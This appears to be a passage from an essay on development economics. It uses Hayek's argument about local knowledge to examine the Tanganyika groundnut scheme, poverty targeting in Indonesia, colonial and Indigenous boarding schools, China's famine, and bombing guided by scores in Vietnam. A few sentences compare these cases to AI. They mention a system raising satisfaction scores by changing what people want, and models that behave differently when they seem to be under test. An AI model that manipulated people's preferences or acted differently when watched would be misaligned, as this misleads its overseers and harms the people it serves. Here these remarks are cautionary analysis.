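|---|---|---|
| Land cleared | 3.21 million acres | under 7% of that |
| Groundnuts planted by the second season | 600,000 acres | about 25,000 acres at Kongwa, the main site |
| Yield per acre | 750 lb | a little over 500 lb in 1948 |
| Money | £24 million in capital for the whole scheme | nearly £36 million written off |

Wakefield's team forecast a yield of 850 pounds an acre, and one speaker in a parliamentary debate pointed out that the government had taken off 100 pounds for safety (Hansard, 1950). The cost estimates were even less accurate. Jätzold, in *Die Nachwirkungen des fehlgeschlagenen Erdnuss-Projekts in Ostafrika*, found that clearing the land cost up to ten times the estimate. Esselborn adds that the scheme bought more groundnuts as seed than it ever harvested.

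Lack of rain was the worst problem at Kongwa. The managers started there largely because a 16-mile branch line could connect it to an existing railway, while the Southern Province still needed a port and a railway. Local people knew the area as the "country of perpetual drought". Esselborn reports that the governor of Tanganyika advised against Kongwa and that the best available weather data showed it was one of the driest regions in the territory. Albert Walter, who had directed meteorology in East Africa since the 1920s, also warned the scheme's other advisers, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

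The planners had some excuse, since there was practically no rainfall data for Kongwa at the time, according to San José State University's account. One gauge, at a church station nearer the hills, had recorded an average of about 24 inches a year since the late 1930s, and the scheme's scientists later set 20 inches as the minimum. But storms on the plain were often only a mile wide. In the 1947–48 season, one unit at Kongwa got 23 inches and another got 14. The following season, in a drought that affected much of Africa, all three units got between 10 and 13. The Museum of English Rural Life (MERL) counts just one year between 1947 and 1951 with enough rain for a groundnut crop. This fits Hayek's warning about statistics, since an average from one gauge hid the differences in rainfall that mattered.

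Wakefield's team saw people at Kongwa growing groundnuts successfully on small plots, and their main evidence seems to have come from digging up a fortieth of an acre in one such field. But a farmer with a small plot can choose the best spot, and can lose the crop in a dry year without losing everything. The team did not find out how local people coped when the crop failed.

The soil also surprised the planners. It was full of clay and quartz, and in the dry season it baked so hard that it wore out an ordinary ploughshare within five hours. In the first harvest, the diggers left about 180 pounds of nuts per acre in the ground. The machines were in poor shape to begin with. *Beating about the Bush (2020)*, a chapter in Nick Westcott's history of the scheme, describes army-surplus bulldozers from beaches in the Philippines, many too rusty to use, and "reconditioned" tractors that had received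 little more than a coat of paint. In March 1948, 81 of the 289 heavy tractors at Kongwa worked.

The scheme soon had to work the soil only in the rainy season, as African farmers had always done. Europeans had called those farmers lazy for it.

After the collapse, Kongwa became a cattle ranch. The Gogo people had grazed cattle there before the British came, as Westcott points out in the Royal African Society's *Developing African agriculture* (2020). Westcott says that small farmers on the other two sites went on to make a good living from tobacco and cashew nuts, and that this would have been the better and cheaper plan from the start. Esselborn reports worse results for the African tenants who took over some of the land. Managers supervised them closely, they earned little, and in the south more than half of them left within a year.

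Most of the knowledge that could have saved the scheme at Kongwa was available and easy to express. The governor and the meteorologist both had it. The organizers bypassed the Colonial Office because they thought it too slow, and they preferred uninhabited land so that they would not have to deal with whoever was using it. Hayek's argument concerns knowledge that can't reach the centre, so it doesn't explain why the organizers refused to listen. Better ways of gathering information would not have helped them much.

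The planners also needed to know some things that nobody knew. The bush at Kongwa had hardly ever been farmed, and no Gogo herder could have told the British what it would cost to clear it with converted tanks. According to Hansard's *Overseas Resources Development Bill*, Maurice Webb, the food minister who took the scaled-down plans to Parliament in 1951, said that only experience could show what was possible. That uncertainty is a good reason to try a few thousand acres first.

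Development economists have drawn few general lessons from the scheme. One of them remarked that it had so many flaws that if it had not failed for one reason, it would have failed for several others.

### Neighbours against a formula in Indonesia

Randomized trials give a better idea of what local knowledge is worth. Identifying who is poor is a good test, because neighbours may know more than officials about what a family earns. In many countries most poor people work informally and have no pay records, so officials can't check a family's income, and a family that wants help has reason to understate it.

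In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to compare three ways of choosing the poorest households. They studied one neighbourhood of about 54 households in each of 640 villages, and assigned each neighbourhood a method by lottery. The households chosen, about 30% of the total, would receive roughly $3, a little more than a day's wage.

In the first group, surveyors went door to door and recorded 49 items for each household, such as the type of roof, whether the family owned a motorbike, and how much schooling the head of the household had. Formulas then used these items to predict the household's consumption per person. The formulas explained about half of the variation in consumption in the data the government used to build them.

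In the second group, the neighbours decided. A facilitator hung a string across a room to represent a scale from poorest to best-off, and held up cards, each naming a household. The villagers compared households with one another until every card had a place on the string, which took a little over an hour and a half on average. The third group used a hybrid, in which the villagers ranked everyone and surveyors then applied the formula to the households near the bottom.

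To judge the results, the economists had commissioned a separate survey of what a sample of households consumed, before anyone in the villages had heard about the grants. They counted an error when a household living on less than about $2 per person a day missed out, or when one above that line got the money. All three methods did rather badly, misclassifying 32% of households overall, and 53% of the poor got nothing.

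The community meetings and the hybrid each had an error rate about 3 percentage points higher than the formula's, although they were at least as good at finding the very poorest. Alatas and colleagues calculated that the gap was too small to significantly affect poverty in a typical program. Yet people were much happier with the meetings, which drew 60% fewer complaints than the formula. Meetings were also cheaper, at $110 per village against $153 for the formula, even counting the value of the villagers' time. The hybrid cost the most and was no more accurate than the meetings alone.

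The neighbours lost some accuracy because they got tired. Early in a meeting they did better than the formula, and towards the end they did worse. But the gap arose mainly because they had a different idea of poverty. They put more weight on whether a household could earn, and ranked widows as poorer than their spending suggested. Their rankings also contained facts about consumption that the formula missed, so they weren't short of information. Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement with the government over who deserves help. Hayek had included people's ends among the things that only they know, and no survey of roofs and motorbikes would have revealed whom the neighbours wanted to help.

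### Favouritism, lies and mistakes

Alatas and colleagues tested whether village leaders would hand the money to their friends when the community was asked who should get it. They restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people, chosen by the neighbourhood head. These small groups made no more errors than open meetings did. In the neighbourhoods that held meetings, leaders and their relatives were less likely to be on the list than under the formula, whatever their income.

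Three dollars may be too little to motivate cheating. Several of the same economists studied larger benefits in *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019) and found that relatives of formal village leaders were more likely to benefit from some Indonesian programs. But they estimated that eliminating this favouritism would raise the programs' welfare benefit by less than 1%. Favouritism could be a much worse problem in places where a chief or landlord controls the land.

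Ordinary neighbours also distort the truth. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of tiny businesses in India to rank their neighbours by how much each would gain from a cash grant. The researchers then gave out grants of about $100 by lottery to test the predictions. On average, a grant raised monthly profits by about 9% of the grant's value. For people ranked in the top third by their neighbours, the estimate was between 24% and 30%.

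However, when the owners believed that their rankings would influence who got a grant, they ranked their friends and relatives higher. Paying people for their answers could reduce this bias, using a rule that compared each person's answers with those of others in the group so that honest answers earned the most. Planners can therefore sometimes learn what people have reason to hide, at least when the sums are small and the questions are well designed. The same payments wouldn't help with tacit knowledge, because people can't put it into words even when they want to.

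Local people are sometimes wrong. Seaweed farmers in Indonesia grow their crop from cut pieces tied to lines in the sea. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein found that these farmers paid no attention to the size of the pieces, although trials on their own plots showed that it affected the yield. Years of experience had not taught them this, because they had never thought to look. Even after taking part in the trials, they did not change their methods until the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the connection. An outsider who compares results across many farms can spot such patterns more easily than the farmers can.

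It can be hard to tell such a mistake from good sense. *The choice of groundnut (Arachis hypogaea) varieties (1986)* reports that small farmers in south-east Tanzania kept growing a slow-maturing groundnut, although faster varieties usually yielded more in trials. The local variety's seeds stay dormant after they ripen, but the faster varieties' seeds don't. A farmer whose harvest might be caught in late rain could reasonably give up some yield for nuts that won't sprout in the ground, though an agronomist might have called that choice stubborn.

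### When discretion in the field helps

Aid agencies must decide how much to leave to their field staff. In *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2018) compared the success ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies, some of which gave their field staff much more freedom than others. Projects did worse in unstable and unpredictable places whichever agency ran them, but their ratings fell less when field staff could use their own judgment.

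Discretion mattered most when success was hard to measure, as in advising a ministry on how to run itself. For a road, where headquarters can count the kilometres and inspect the surface, tight control worked about as well or better. Discretion wasn't randomly assigned, and the ratings came from the agencies' own evaluations, so other differences between agencies could explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern fits Hayek's reasoning, which implies that field staff have the biggest advantage over headquarters where conditions change quickly and the important facts don't fit on a form.

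## Improvement by whose standard: mission schools and boarding schools

The Indonesian villagers who ranked their neighbours disagreed with the government about who was poor, but the ranking didn't change what either side cared about. Schools are harder to judge because they can change what pupils value as well as what they know. Suppose missionaries take in a farmer's son, and he grows up to be a clerk who looks down on farming. If he says the school improved his life, he may be right, or he may be repeating what it taught him.

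There are three standards for judging a program like this:

- The intervener's measures. A missionary might count baptisms, an official might count trained clerks, and an economist usually counts years of schooling and income.
- The subjects' earlier values. Before the program began, would the people affected have called the result an improvement? For young children, this mostly means asking what their parents wanted.
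- Approval after the fact. Looking back, are the people affected glad it happened?

Curing a child of malaria is an improvement by the standards of the official, the parents and the child, but teaching a child to leave home for good may not be. The official counts it as a success, the parents count it as a loss, and the child may grow up to be glad, sorry or both.

Each standard has a weakness. Interveners overlook whatever they don't measure, as the Prussian foresters did. People's earlier values can rest on ignorance, since someone who has never seen a book can hardly have a considered view of reading. The program itself can produce people's later approval. If the farmer's son would have been just as content as a farmer, we can't tell from his contentment as a clerk which life was better for him. An AI system that used people's later satisfaction as its standard could score well by changing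 what they wanted, even if nobody intended that.

We can't dismiss all later approval of a school just because the school shaped its pupils' values. Every school does this to some extent, and some do it openly, as Tanzania's did with political education. Approval counts for more when the people giving it know both ways of life and are free to complain, and when people who never went through the program agree.

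### The first pupils in Benin

Some of the best evidence on early colonial schooling comes from Benin, which France conquered in the 1890s. Catholic missionaries opened a school at Zagnanado in 1895, and colonial authorities opened three more further north between 1911 and 1922. The founders wanted translators, nurses, accountants and guards for the new administration. Many local people wanted nothing to do with them, and the French government complained of mistrust and resentment in a 1906 report.

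*Education and Human Capital Externalities* (Wantchekon, Klašnja and Novta, 2015) traced the first two cohorts of pupils at each school. It compared them with people of the same age from the same village who didn't go to school, and with people from an otherwise similar village 7 to 20 kilometres away, too far for children to walk to school. Most of the first pupils had died, so field researchers interviewed relatives and neighbours and checked their answers against archives and second informants.

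Chance seems to have played a large part in who got an education. According to a 2012 draft of the study, school officials picked children without knowing them or their families, and local chiefs were often reluctant to send their own children. The draft also says the missionaries ended up at Zagnanado because swarms of mosquitoes stopped them from travelling further.

| | Pupils | Unschooled, same village | Unschooled, village without a school |
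|---|---|---|---|
| Worked as farmers | 14% | 78% | 84% |
| Belonged to a political party | 43% | 11% | 5% |
| Next generation: at least primary schooling | 67% | 52% | 27% |
| Next generation: university | 10% | 5% | under 1% |

The pupils' unschooled neighbours lived no better than people in the villages without a school, but their children did much better. After allowing for differences such as family size and decade of birth, Wantchekon and colleagues estimate that growing up in a village with a school raised a child's chance of getting at least primary schooling by about 35 percentage points, even if nobody in the family had been to school. Having an educated parent or uncle added another 14 points.

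The estimates for pupils are more reliable than those for whole villages. The comparison covers only four villages with schools and four without, and families in the school villages had more children, which makes the next generation harder to compare. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those extra children, the village effect disappears. The gains may also be unusually large because hardly anyone else could read or speak French. *What Schooling Did*, a commentary from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, suggests treating these gains as an upper limit on what schooling would bring in most places today.

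The schools mostly worked by their founders' measures, since 37% of the pupils became civil servants, but those civil servants weren't always loyal. Donou Marc, one of the first pupils at Zagnanado, became president of the local traditional court, and a colonial administrator described him as a deceptive, anti-French provocateur.

The best evidence that the schools were an improvement by local standards comes from parents who had never been to school. Wantchekon and colleagues compared pairs of villages a mile or two apart and about equally far from the nearest school. In each pair, one village had sent a child to the first classes and the other had not. In Vedji, which had, 33 unschooled parents later enrolled a child, compared with none in neighbouring Veme. The counts in the other three pairs were 25 to 0, 12 to 1 and about 30 to 4. One illiterate farmer, Houedete, made his son read his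 lecture notes aloud every night and let him make friends only with children who went to school.

No teacher had tried to change these parents' values. They had seen what became of their neighbours' children and wanted the same for their own. Still, French was valuable largely because the French were in charge, and a father could want his son to learn the conquerors' language while wishing they had never come.

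### Missions went to promising places first

Claims about mission schooling over much longer periods need more caution. Jesuit priests began founding missions among the Guaraní of South America in 1609, and taught reading, writing and crafts until the Spanish crown expelled them in 1767. In *The Mission*, Valencia Caicedo (2019) found that 250 years later, people in the former mission areas still get 10 to 15% more schooling, or about one extra year where the average would otherwise be eight. The paper's 2017 draft also reports incomes about 10% higher there.

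The Jesuits may have chosen better land, so Valencia Caicedo compared their missions with places where Jesuits had started a mission and abandoned it, and with nearby Franciscan missions. This is a much fairer comparison than with empty countryside, although the Jesuits may have abandoned the less promising sites. The results also describe the people who live in these areas now, and do not show whether the Guaraní of 1650 thought they had gained from the missions.

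In Africa, missionaries' choice of location makes it hard to measure the effects of missions. *The Economics of Missionary Expansion* (Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi, 2022) uses yearly records of missions in Ghana from 1751 to 1932, along with data on 43 African countries before 1924, and finds that missionaries settled first in healthier, richer and more accessible places and reached poorer ones later. If a town on the railway had an early mission and is prosperous today, the railway may be the reason. The researchers' summary for the African Economic History Network adds that errors in the old mission atlases, which many studies rely on, can also make missions look more beneficial than they were.

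In an earlier paper on Ghana, *Christianization without Economic Development* (2021), the same three economists found no link between missions and local economic development, in colonial times or today, but they did find some signs that missions had raised education. *When selection trumps persistence*, a study that uses an 1849 census of mission stations in South Africa, raises the further problem that people moved to and from the stations, so the families who stayed may already have been unusually keen on schooling.

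These warnings hardly apply to the main result from Benin, which comes from comparing children from the same village, but they weaken the case that missions made whole regions richer.

### Schools that took children away

The governments of the United States and Canada used schools to separate Indigenous children from their families. American officials already had day schools and boarding schools on the reservations, but thought parents still had too much influence there. In 1879 Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, opened the first off-reservation boarding school in the federal system in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. His aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

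Maruthiah (2024), in *Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations*, describes how these schools worked. Children typically stayed for three to five years without going home. The schools banned tribal languages and religions, mixed children from different tribes so they would have to speak English, and placed some children with white families for up to a year. In the early years, officials took some children by force. In 1893 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs began to require the parents' consent, on the ground that "even ignorant and superstitious parents have rights." Congress then banned government employees from withholding food rations to get that consent. The government repeated the ban on forced removals in 1917, so some officials were probably ignoring it.

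In Canada, churches ran the residential schools, and the federal government funded them and enforced attendance. According to Feir's *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (2013), from 1920 the law required every "Indian child" aged seven to fifteen to attend whatever school officials designated. Where the only school was residential, the child had to live there. Truancy officers could take children from their homes, and parents who refused risked a fine or prison. From 1945 they could also lose a monthly family allowance. In the 1950s and early 1960s, officials classed between 40 and 75% of the children in these schools as neglected. Feir thinks many of them may have been well cared for by families whose way of life the officials misunderstood.

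There is good evidence that Indigenous parents wanted their children educated, but most did not want residential schools, and many tried to keep their children out of them. By the parents' own standards, then, schooling could be an improvement, but taking the children away was a harm.

Many children died at these schools. The US Department of the Interior's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Report Volume 2* (2024) covers 417 federal schools, and NICWA, a Native American child welfare organization, says the investigation confirmed at least 973 deaths. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's history of the residential schools, *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), cites a government estimate that at least 150,000 children attended them. Scientific American's *Indigenous Children Are Still Dying in Boarding Schools* reports that the commission identified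 4,120 children who died, or about one in 36, with many more unidentified. Tuberculosis and other diseases were among the causes. These minimum counts don't show how many deaths the schools caused, because some of the children might have caught tuberculosis even if they had stayed home.

### What happened to the survivors

Officials deliberately chose children from more traditional families for Canada's residential schools, so former pupils would have differed from other Indigenous adults anyway. A simple comparison of the two groups ignores this and makes the schools look useless even by the government's standards. In a 1991 survey, former pupils were no more likely to have finished high school, less likely to have a job, and more likely to speak an Indigenous language at home.

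Feir got around this by using a dispute between church and state. After 1945, the government wanted to close the residential schools, but the Catholic Church resisted, especially where it had few other institutions nearby. Feir used the Catholic share of the local non-Indigenous population in 1941 to predict how quickly attendance would fall in each area. Church politics could therefore give two children with similar backgrounds different chances of going to a residential school.

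The table's first column of figures comes from Feir's 2013 version. The second shows the effects relative to how common each outcome would otherwise have been, as the economist Randall Akee reported them in ICT, a Native American news outlet.

| Effect of attending a residential school | Percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | +17 | +38% |
| Employed | +15 | +30% |
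| Received government transfers | −16 | −42% |
| Lived in an Indigenous community | −16 | −33% |
| Took part in traditional activities | −10 | −53% |
| Spoke an Indigenous language at home | −8 | −26% |

These large effects depend on an assumption that nobody can fully check. For example, if discrimination against Indigenous workers fell faster in the areas where church politics kept children in residential schools longer, the estimated effect of the schools would include jobs that came from the drop in discrimination. The published version, *The long term effects of forcible assimilation policy* (Feir 2016), finds substantial effects on average but not at highly abusive schools. The 2013 version finds that pupils at those schools lost their cultural connections without gaining economically.

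The gains in schooling did not carry over to the next generation. Feir (2015) found in *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* that children whose mothers had attended these schools were healthier but did worse at school. Jones calls this a puzzle in *An Economic Analysis of the Treaty Right to Education*, since educated parents usually have better-educated children.

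The evidence on former pupils' health is also mixed. *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930* (Auld and Feir 2019) found that residential schooling made people taller on average, which usually indicates better nutrition or less disease in childhood. A study of American Indians on the Northern Plains, described by its researcher in an article that Giving Compass republished, found that people who had been to boarding school were in poorer health as adults. That study lacked a source of chance variation like Feir's, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

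*The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (Gregg, 2018) compares US reservations by the share of pupils they sent to off-reservation schools between 1911 and 1932. Reservations that sent a larger share now have higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. They also have more people who speak only English. As a check, Gregg used each reservation's distance from a boarding school that later closed to predict how many children it would have sent, and found similar results.

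Maruthiah studied earlier pupils and found no such economic gains. Recruiters reached different reservations in different years and rarely took anyone over 20, so Maruthiah could compare men young enough to go when recruiters first came with men from the same reservation who were already too old. By 1910 the younger men were more likely to speak English, to have a white wife and to give their sons biblical or saints' names. They were no more likely to have a job or own a home, and if anything they worked in lower-paid occupations. Many had gone back to reservations where the land was bad for farming and few people needed the trades they had learned.

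Both American studies may be right. The men in Maruthiah's study went to school before off-reservation schools taught beyond roughly the eighth grade, while some of the pupils in Gregg's data went in the 1920s, when the schools had begun to offer a high school curriculum. The benefits may also have taken decades to appear, in which case they went mainly to people who had never been taken from home.

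### Do the gains justify the schools?

Gregg warns against reading the results as an endorsement of forced assimilation. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) quotes, Gregg says that costs to the first generation, which the data don't show, might outweigh the gains. Still, someone could use these studies to defend the schools, with an argument like this:

1. Pupils got more education and better jobs than they would have had otherwise.
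2. This was an improvement by standards that the pupils or their families could accept.
3. The benefits outweighed the harm.
4. Schooling that families chose freely would not have brought the same benefits.

The claim about education and jobs is plausible for the average Canadian pupil who survived to 1991. It is wrong about the early American pupils, at least on jobs, and apparently about children at the most abusive Canadian schools.

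Whether families could accept the results as an improvement depends on which results one counts. Most parents probably wanted their children to be able to earn a living, but few would have seen it as progress that their children gave up their traditions and moved away. The governments wanted both, so an official would have counted both as successes.

Appealing to pupils' later approval doesn't support the argument either. Former pupils in Canada won the largest class action settlement in the country's history, which is hard to reconcile with general gratitude. In the United States, at least 10 of the 18 people on the founding committee of the Society of American Indians, the first civil rights organization run by Native Americans, had attended off-reservation schools. In its 1913 platform, the society called for reforms to the school system. The schools had helped to produce educated leaders,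 as their founders hoped, and those leaders valued education enough to demand that it be improved.

The benefits are hard to weigh against the harm because the studies measure the benefits much better. The 1991 survey could not include children who had died at school, and it left out people who were in prison or homeless. None of these economic studies puts a value on what parents lost when officials took their children, or on a language that grandchildren can no longer speak. Even if the total came out positive, the benefits and the harm often fell on different people. Higher income on a reservation today does not help a child who died at Carlisle or that child's parents.

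The claim that schools had to take children by force is the weakest part of the argument. Feir compared residential schools with the same government's alternative, often an underfunded day school with unqualified teachers. The gains are therefore relative to bad alternatives, and we can't tell from them what a good local school would have achieved. In Benin, most of the first pupils lived at home and walked to school, and their lives changed enormously. That is good evidence that schools didn't need to separate children from their parents, but weaker evidence about consent, since officials had picked the pupils in a newly conquered country. Indonesia later raised schooling by building schools near children's homes.

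The American records support the same conclusion. According to Maruthiah, off-reservation schools taught at about the same level as boarding schools on the reservations and cost about as much, roughly $150 per pupil in 1900. The greater distance mainly added separation from the family. Day schools were worse, with fewer teachers and little beyond primary lessons, but they cost only $48 per pupil. For the cost of sending one child away, the government could have taught three in day schools or tripled its spending on one day pupil. In 1907 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Francis Leupp, argued for closing the off-reservation schools and expanding the day schools.

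## Feedback: why failing programs kept going

Leupp was in charge of the American off-reservation boarding schools when he argued for closing them in 1907, yet they were still taking pupils in the 1920s. Many failing programs similarly continued even though their organizers had some sign that things were going badly, or could easily have got one.

Feedback is information about results that reaches those in charge and makes them change course. Suppose a ministry installs a pump in a village and the pump breaks. It may stay broken for any of three reasons:

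- Nobody sends the bad news. The villagers can't reach the ministry, or are afraid to complain.
- Somebody sends a false version. The district officer wants a promotion and reports that the pump works.
- The news arrives, but nobody has to act on it. The minister reads that the pump is broken and loses nothing by ignoring it.

An electronic sensor on the pump might solve the first two problems, but it wouldn't give the minister any reason to care.

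### China's famine and where people died

The famine of 1959 to 1961 in China killed more people than any other in history, with estimates from 16.5 to 45 million. It came during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to raise farm and factory output quickly. By then the state controlled almost everything to do with food. It had banned private grain trading and storage, and farmers ate in communal kitchens and were not free to move away. After each autumn harvest the government took part of the grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign equipment and build up reserves.

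Grain output per head fell by about 15% in 1959, and the government took a larger share than before. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that these changes alone could not have caused the famine. They calculate that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give everyone there 2,329 calories a day. They estimate that the average person, counting children and the old, needed 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. If there was enough on average, some places must have had far less than others.

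The survival figure looks very low for people who had to live on it for months, and other data give a bleaker average. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, collected county records showing that the grain left to farmers fell below 165 kilograms per person a year during the famine, or about 1,620 calories a day, which is too little for heavy farm work. But both studies find that some places fared much worse than others.

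Surprisingly, death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, a pattern that Meng and colleagues found in no other years. They didn't trust the harvest figures of the time, so they estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. Among people born around the famine, fewer had survived in counties with good conditions for growing grain.

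### A quota that ignores the harvest

Meng and colleagues blame the way the government set its grain quotas. The government fixed quotas at the start of the year, using the latest harvest it had verified. Verification often took more than twelve months, so the figures could be two years old or more. Productive places owed a larger share of their expected harvest, regardless of how much they actually grew.

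In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain to survive. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B grows 170, but in one year out of five both harvests fall by 20%. Planners therefore expect an average of 240 tons from A (0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 200) and 163 from B. They want to divide the expected 403 tons equally, about 134 tons each, so they set quotas of 106 tons for A and 29 for B and send that grain to the city.

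| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year, fixed quota | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year, equal shares | 112 | 112 | 112 |

In a bad year people starve in A, the region that grew the most. Its harvest is 40 tons below the forecast and B's is 27 below, but the quotas stay the same. Together the two regions keep 201 tons, just over the 200 they need, so the famine does not show in the rural total. If the planners had waited for the harvest and divided it equally, everyone would have had enough.

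Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. The estimate is rough because they had to reconstruct what the planners expected each province to grow. Slow information and a rule that nobody could adjust in time are enough for the mechanism to operate, even without liars or fanatics.

Local leaders knew the size of the harvest much better than Beijing did. Some under-reported it to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and others over-reported it to impress their superiors. A rigid quota, which didn't depend on that year's report, gave them less reason to lie. But it also stayed the same when they honestly reported a bad harvest.

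### Why officials inflated the harvest

False reports still got into the system. He and Wu describe local officials competing to announce record yields, which the party newspaper celebrated. The national figures overstated the grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The state demanded 80 to 90% of any surplus, so officials who had invented a surplus had to deliver most of it. Empty grain stores should have shown these officials that the figures were wrong, but they accused farmers of hiding the grain, searched their homes and cut off their rations.

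Fear was one reason officials lied about the harvest. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics as "rightists". Nearly half a million people were purged, many of them officials, and criticizing the grain policy was one of the main reasons. Using victim counts for about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that officials later exaggerated the harvest more where the purge had been heavier.

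A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to leave its farmers less than 165 kilograms of grain each. Its expected death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with fewer victims. This estimate compares how counties changed after 1957, and those with heavier purges were not already diverging from the others before then. The purge therefore probably caused deaths, but its effect was small compared with the differences between counties. Meng and colleagues likewise found that a province's productivity predicted its famine deaths far better than measures of its leaders' political zeal.

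The evidence on ambition is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) reported that the political rank of provincial leaders could explain almost 17% of the excess death rate. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published it, warned that the article might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable. The original data were no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only leaders just above and just below the line for full membership of the party's Central Committee, and also found that rank affected how much grain they took.

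AI developers face a related problem with models that behave differently when they seem to be under test.

Some accurate news did reach the top. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959, months before that year's grain collection. Many of his colleagues didn't believe him, or thought any shortfall came from lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao dismissed him. About seven men made nearly all the decisions on grain, and Mao had cut their meetings from two a week to six a year. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims were already dead. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

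### Scoring villages in Vietnam

The United States wanted to build a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American troops, and Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted statistics to show whether this was working. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a history of those statistics, shows how they changed what people did. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. Patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, instead of places where they were more likely to find insurgents.

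Commanders also suppressed numbers they disliked. In 1967, intelligence officers wanted to raise their estimates of enemy strength substantially. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. When the Tet Offensive began in January 1968, the official count of North Vietnamese regular troops in the South was 55,744. By July, analysts said the January figure should have been 93,501.

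The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was an attempt to measure government control village by village. Every month, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A, for secure and well governed, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets the insurgents controlled. *The War in Numbers* says that officers whose careers depended on progress often pushed the grades up, though the grades were probably still more realistic than the counts of enemy dead.

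*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), an evaluation for the US Army, concluded that the advisers were not inflating their grades. It compared advisers' grades with those of the study's analysts in 28 districts. The two agreed in 20 districts, and the adviser's grade was higher in seven and lower in one. Six of the seven advisers who gave higher grades were among the 12 who had no training in Vietnamese. With so few cases this could be chance, but it suggests that some grades were too high because the advisers couldn't talk to people in Vietnamese, not because they were dishonest.

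Pool and colleagues also found that superiors weren't yet using the grades to judge advisers. Most staff at higher levels used them mainly for briefings. The researchers warned that superiors could start judging advisers by the grades as they became more prominent, so the two accounts may describe different periods.

In 1969 a computer took over the grading. Advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group in the same way:

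1. It started by giving the hamlet an equal chance of belonging to each of five classes, from very insecure (1 point) to very secure (5 points).
2. It adjusted these chances after each answer with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. It calculated the average number of points. A hamlet with a 49% chance of being in the top class and a 51% chance of being in the next one got 4.49.
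4. It rounded the result to a whole number, here 4. With the chances reversed, the hamlet would have had 4.51 and got a 5.

It then combined the rounded scores into one overall security score. Military planners saw only this final number, and the Air Force used it as one factor in deciding where to bomb. As a result, the Air Force was more likely to bomb a hamlet just below a cut-off than an almost identical one just above it.

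Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used these cut-offs to measure the effects of the bombing. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had an insurgent guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; overall, 38% of villages had one. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points, and access to primary school by 16 points. During a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody passed them on, being just below a cut-off had no such effects.

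Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. The planners had fairly good information but responded to it in the wrong way. Many of them assumed that force would bring villages under control. As President Johnson's national security adviser, the modernization theorist Walt Rostow had called for a "ruthless projection to the peasantry" of the government's power. The planners could see from the score that a hamlet was in trouble, but not that their own bombs were the reason. To learn that, they needed to compare bombed hamlets with similar ones they had left alone, as Dell and Querubin did almost fifty years later with the same scores. An AI system could make the same mistake if it tracked how people were doing but never tested its own remedies.

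### A project in Lesotho that failed at farming

Some aid projects also kept going for years without meeting their goals. James Ferguson's 1990 book *The Anti-Politics Machine* follows one that the World Bank and the Canadian government funded in Thaba-Tseka, a mountain district of Lesotho. The planners saw the district's people as isolated subsistence farmers and wanted to turn them into commercial ones, mainly by improving livestock and opening up markets.

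Ferguson found that these farmers weren't isolated. Men from Lesotho had worked in South African mines for generations, and most rural income came from their wages. The miners bought cattle as savings for when they could no longer work in the mines, so they had little interest in selling them. When the project fenced off pasture for grazing association members who had improved animals, other people cut the fence and grazed their herds there.

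The farming side of the project achieved almost nothing. But the project also built a road and a district centre, which the government used to bring more officials, police and soldiers into the mountains. Ferguson did not think anyone had planned this. In his view, development agencies needed problems that a project could solve. An accurate report would have said that people in Thaba-Tseka were poor largely because of mine wages and South African politics, and an agricultural agency could not have acted on that. The people who could have stopped the project didn't suffer from its mistakes, and the government gained from it.

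One case can't show that aid usually works this way. Ferguson's explanation is also hard to test, because almost any large project leaves offices and roads that a government can use. The residents may have valued the road, too.

### The Millennium Villages

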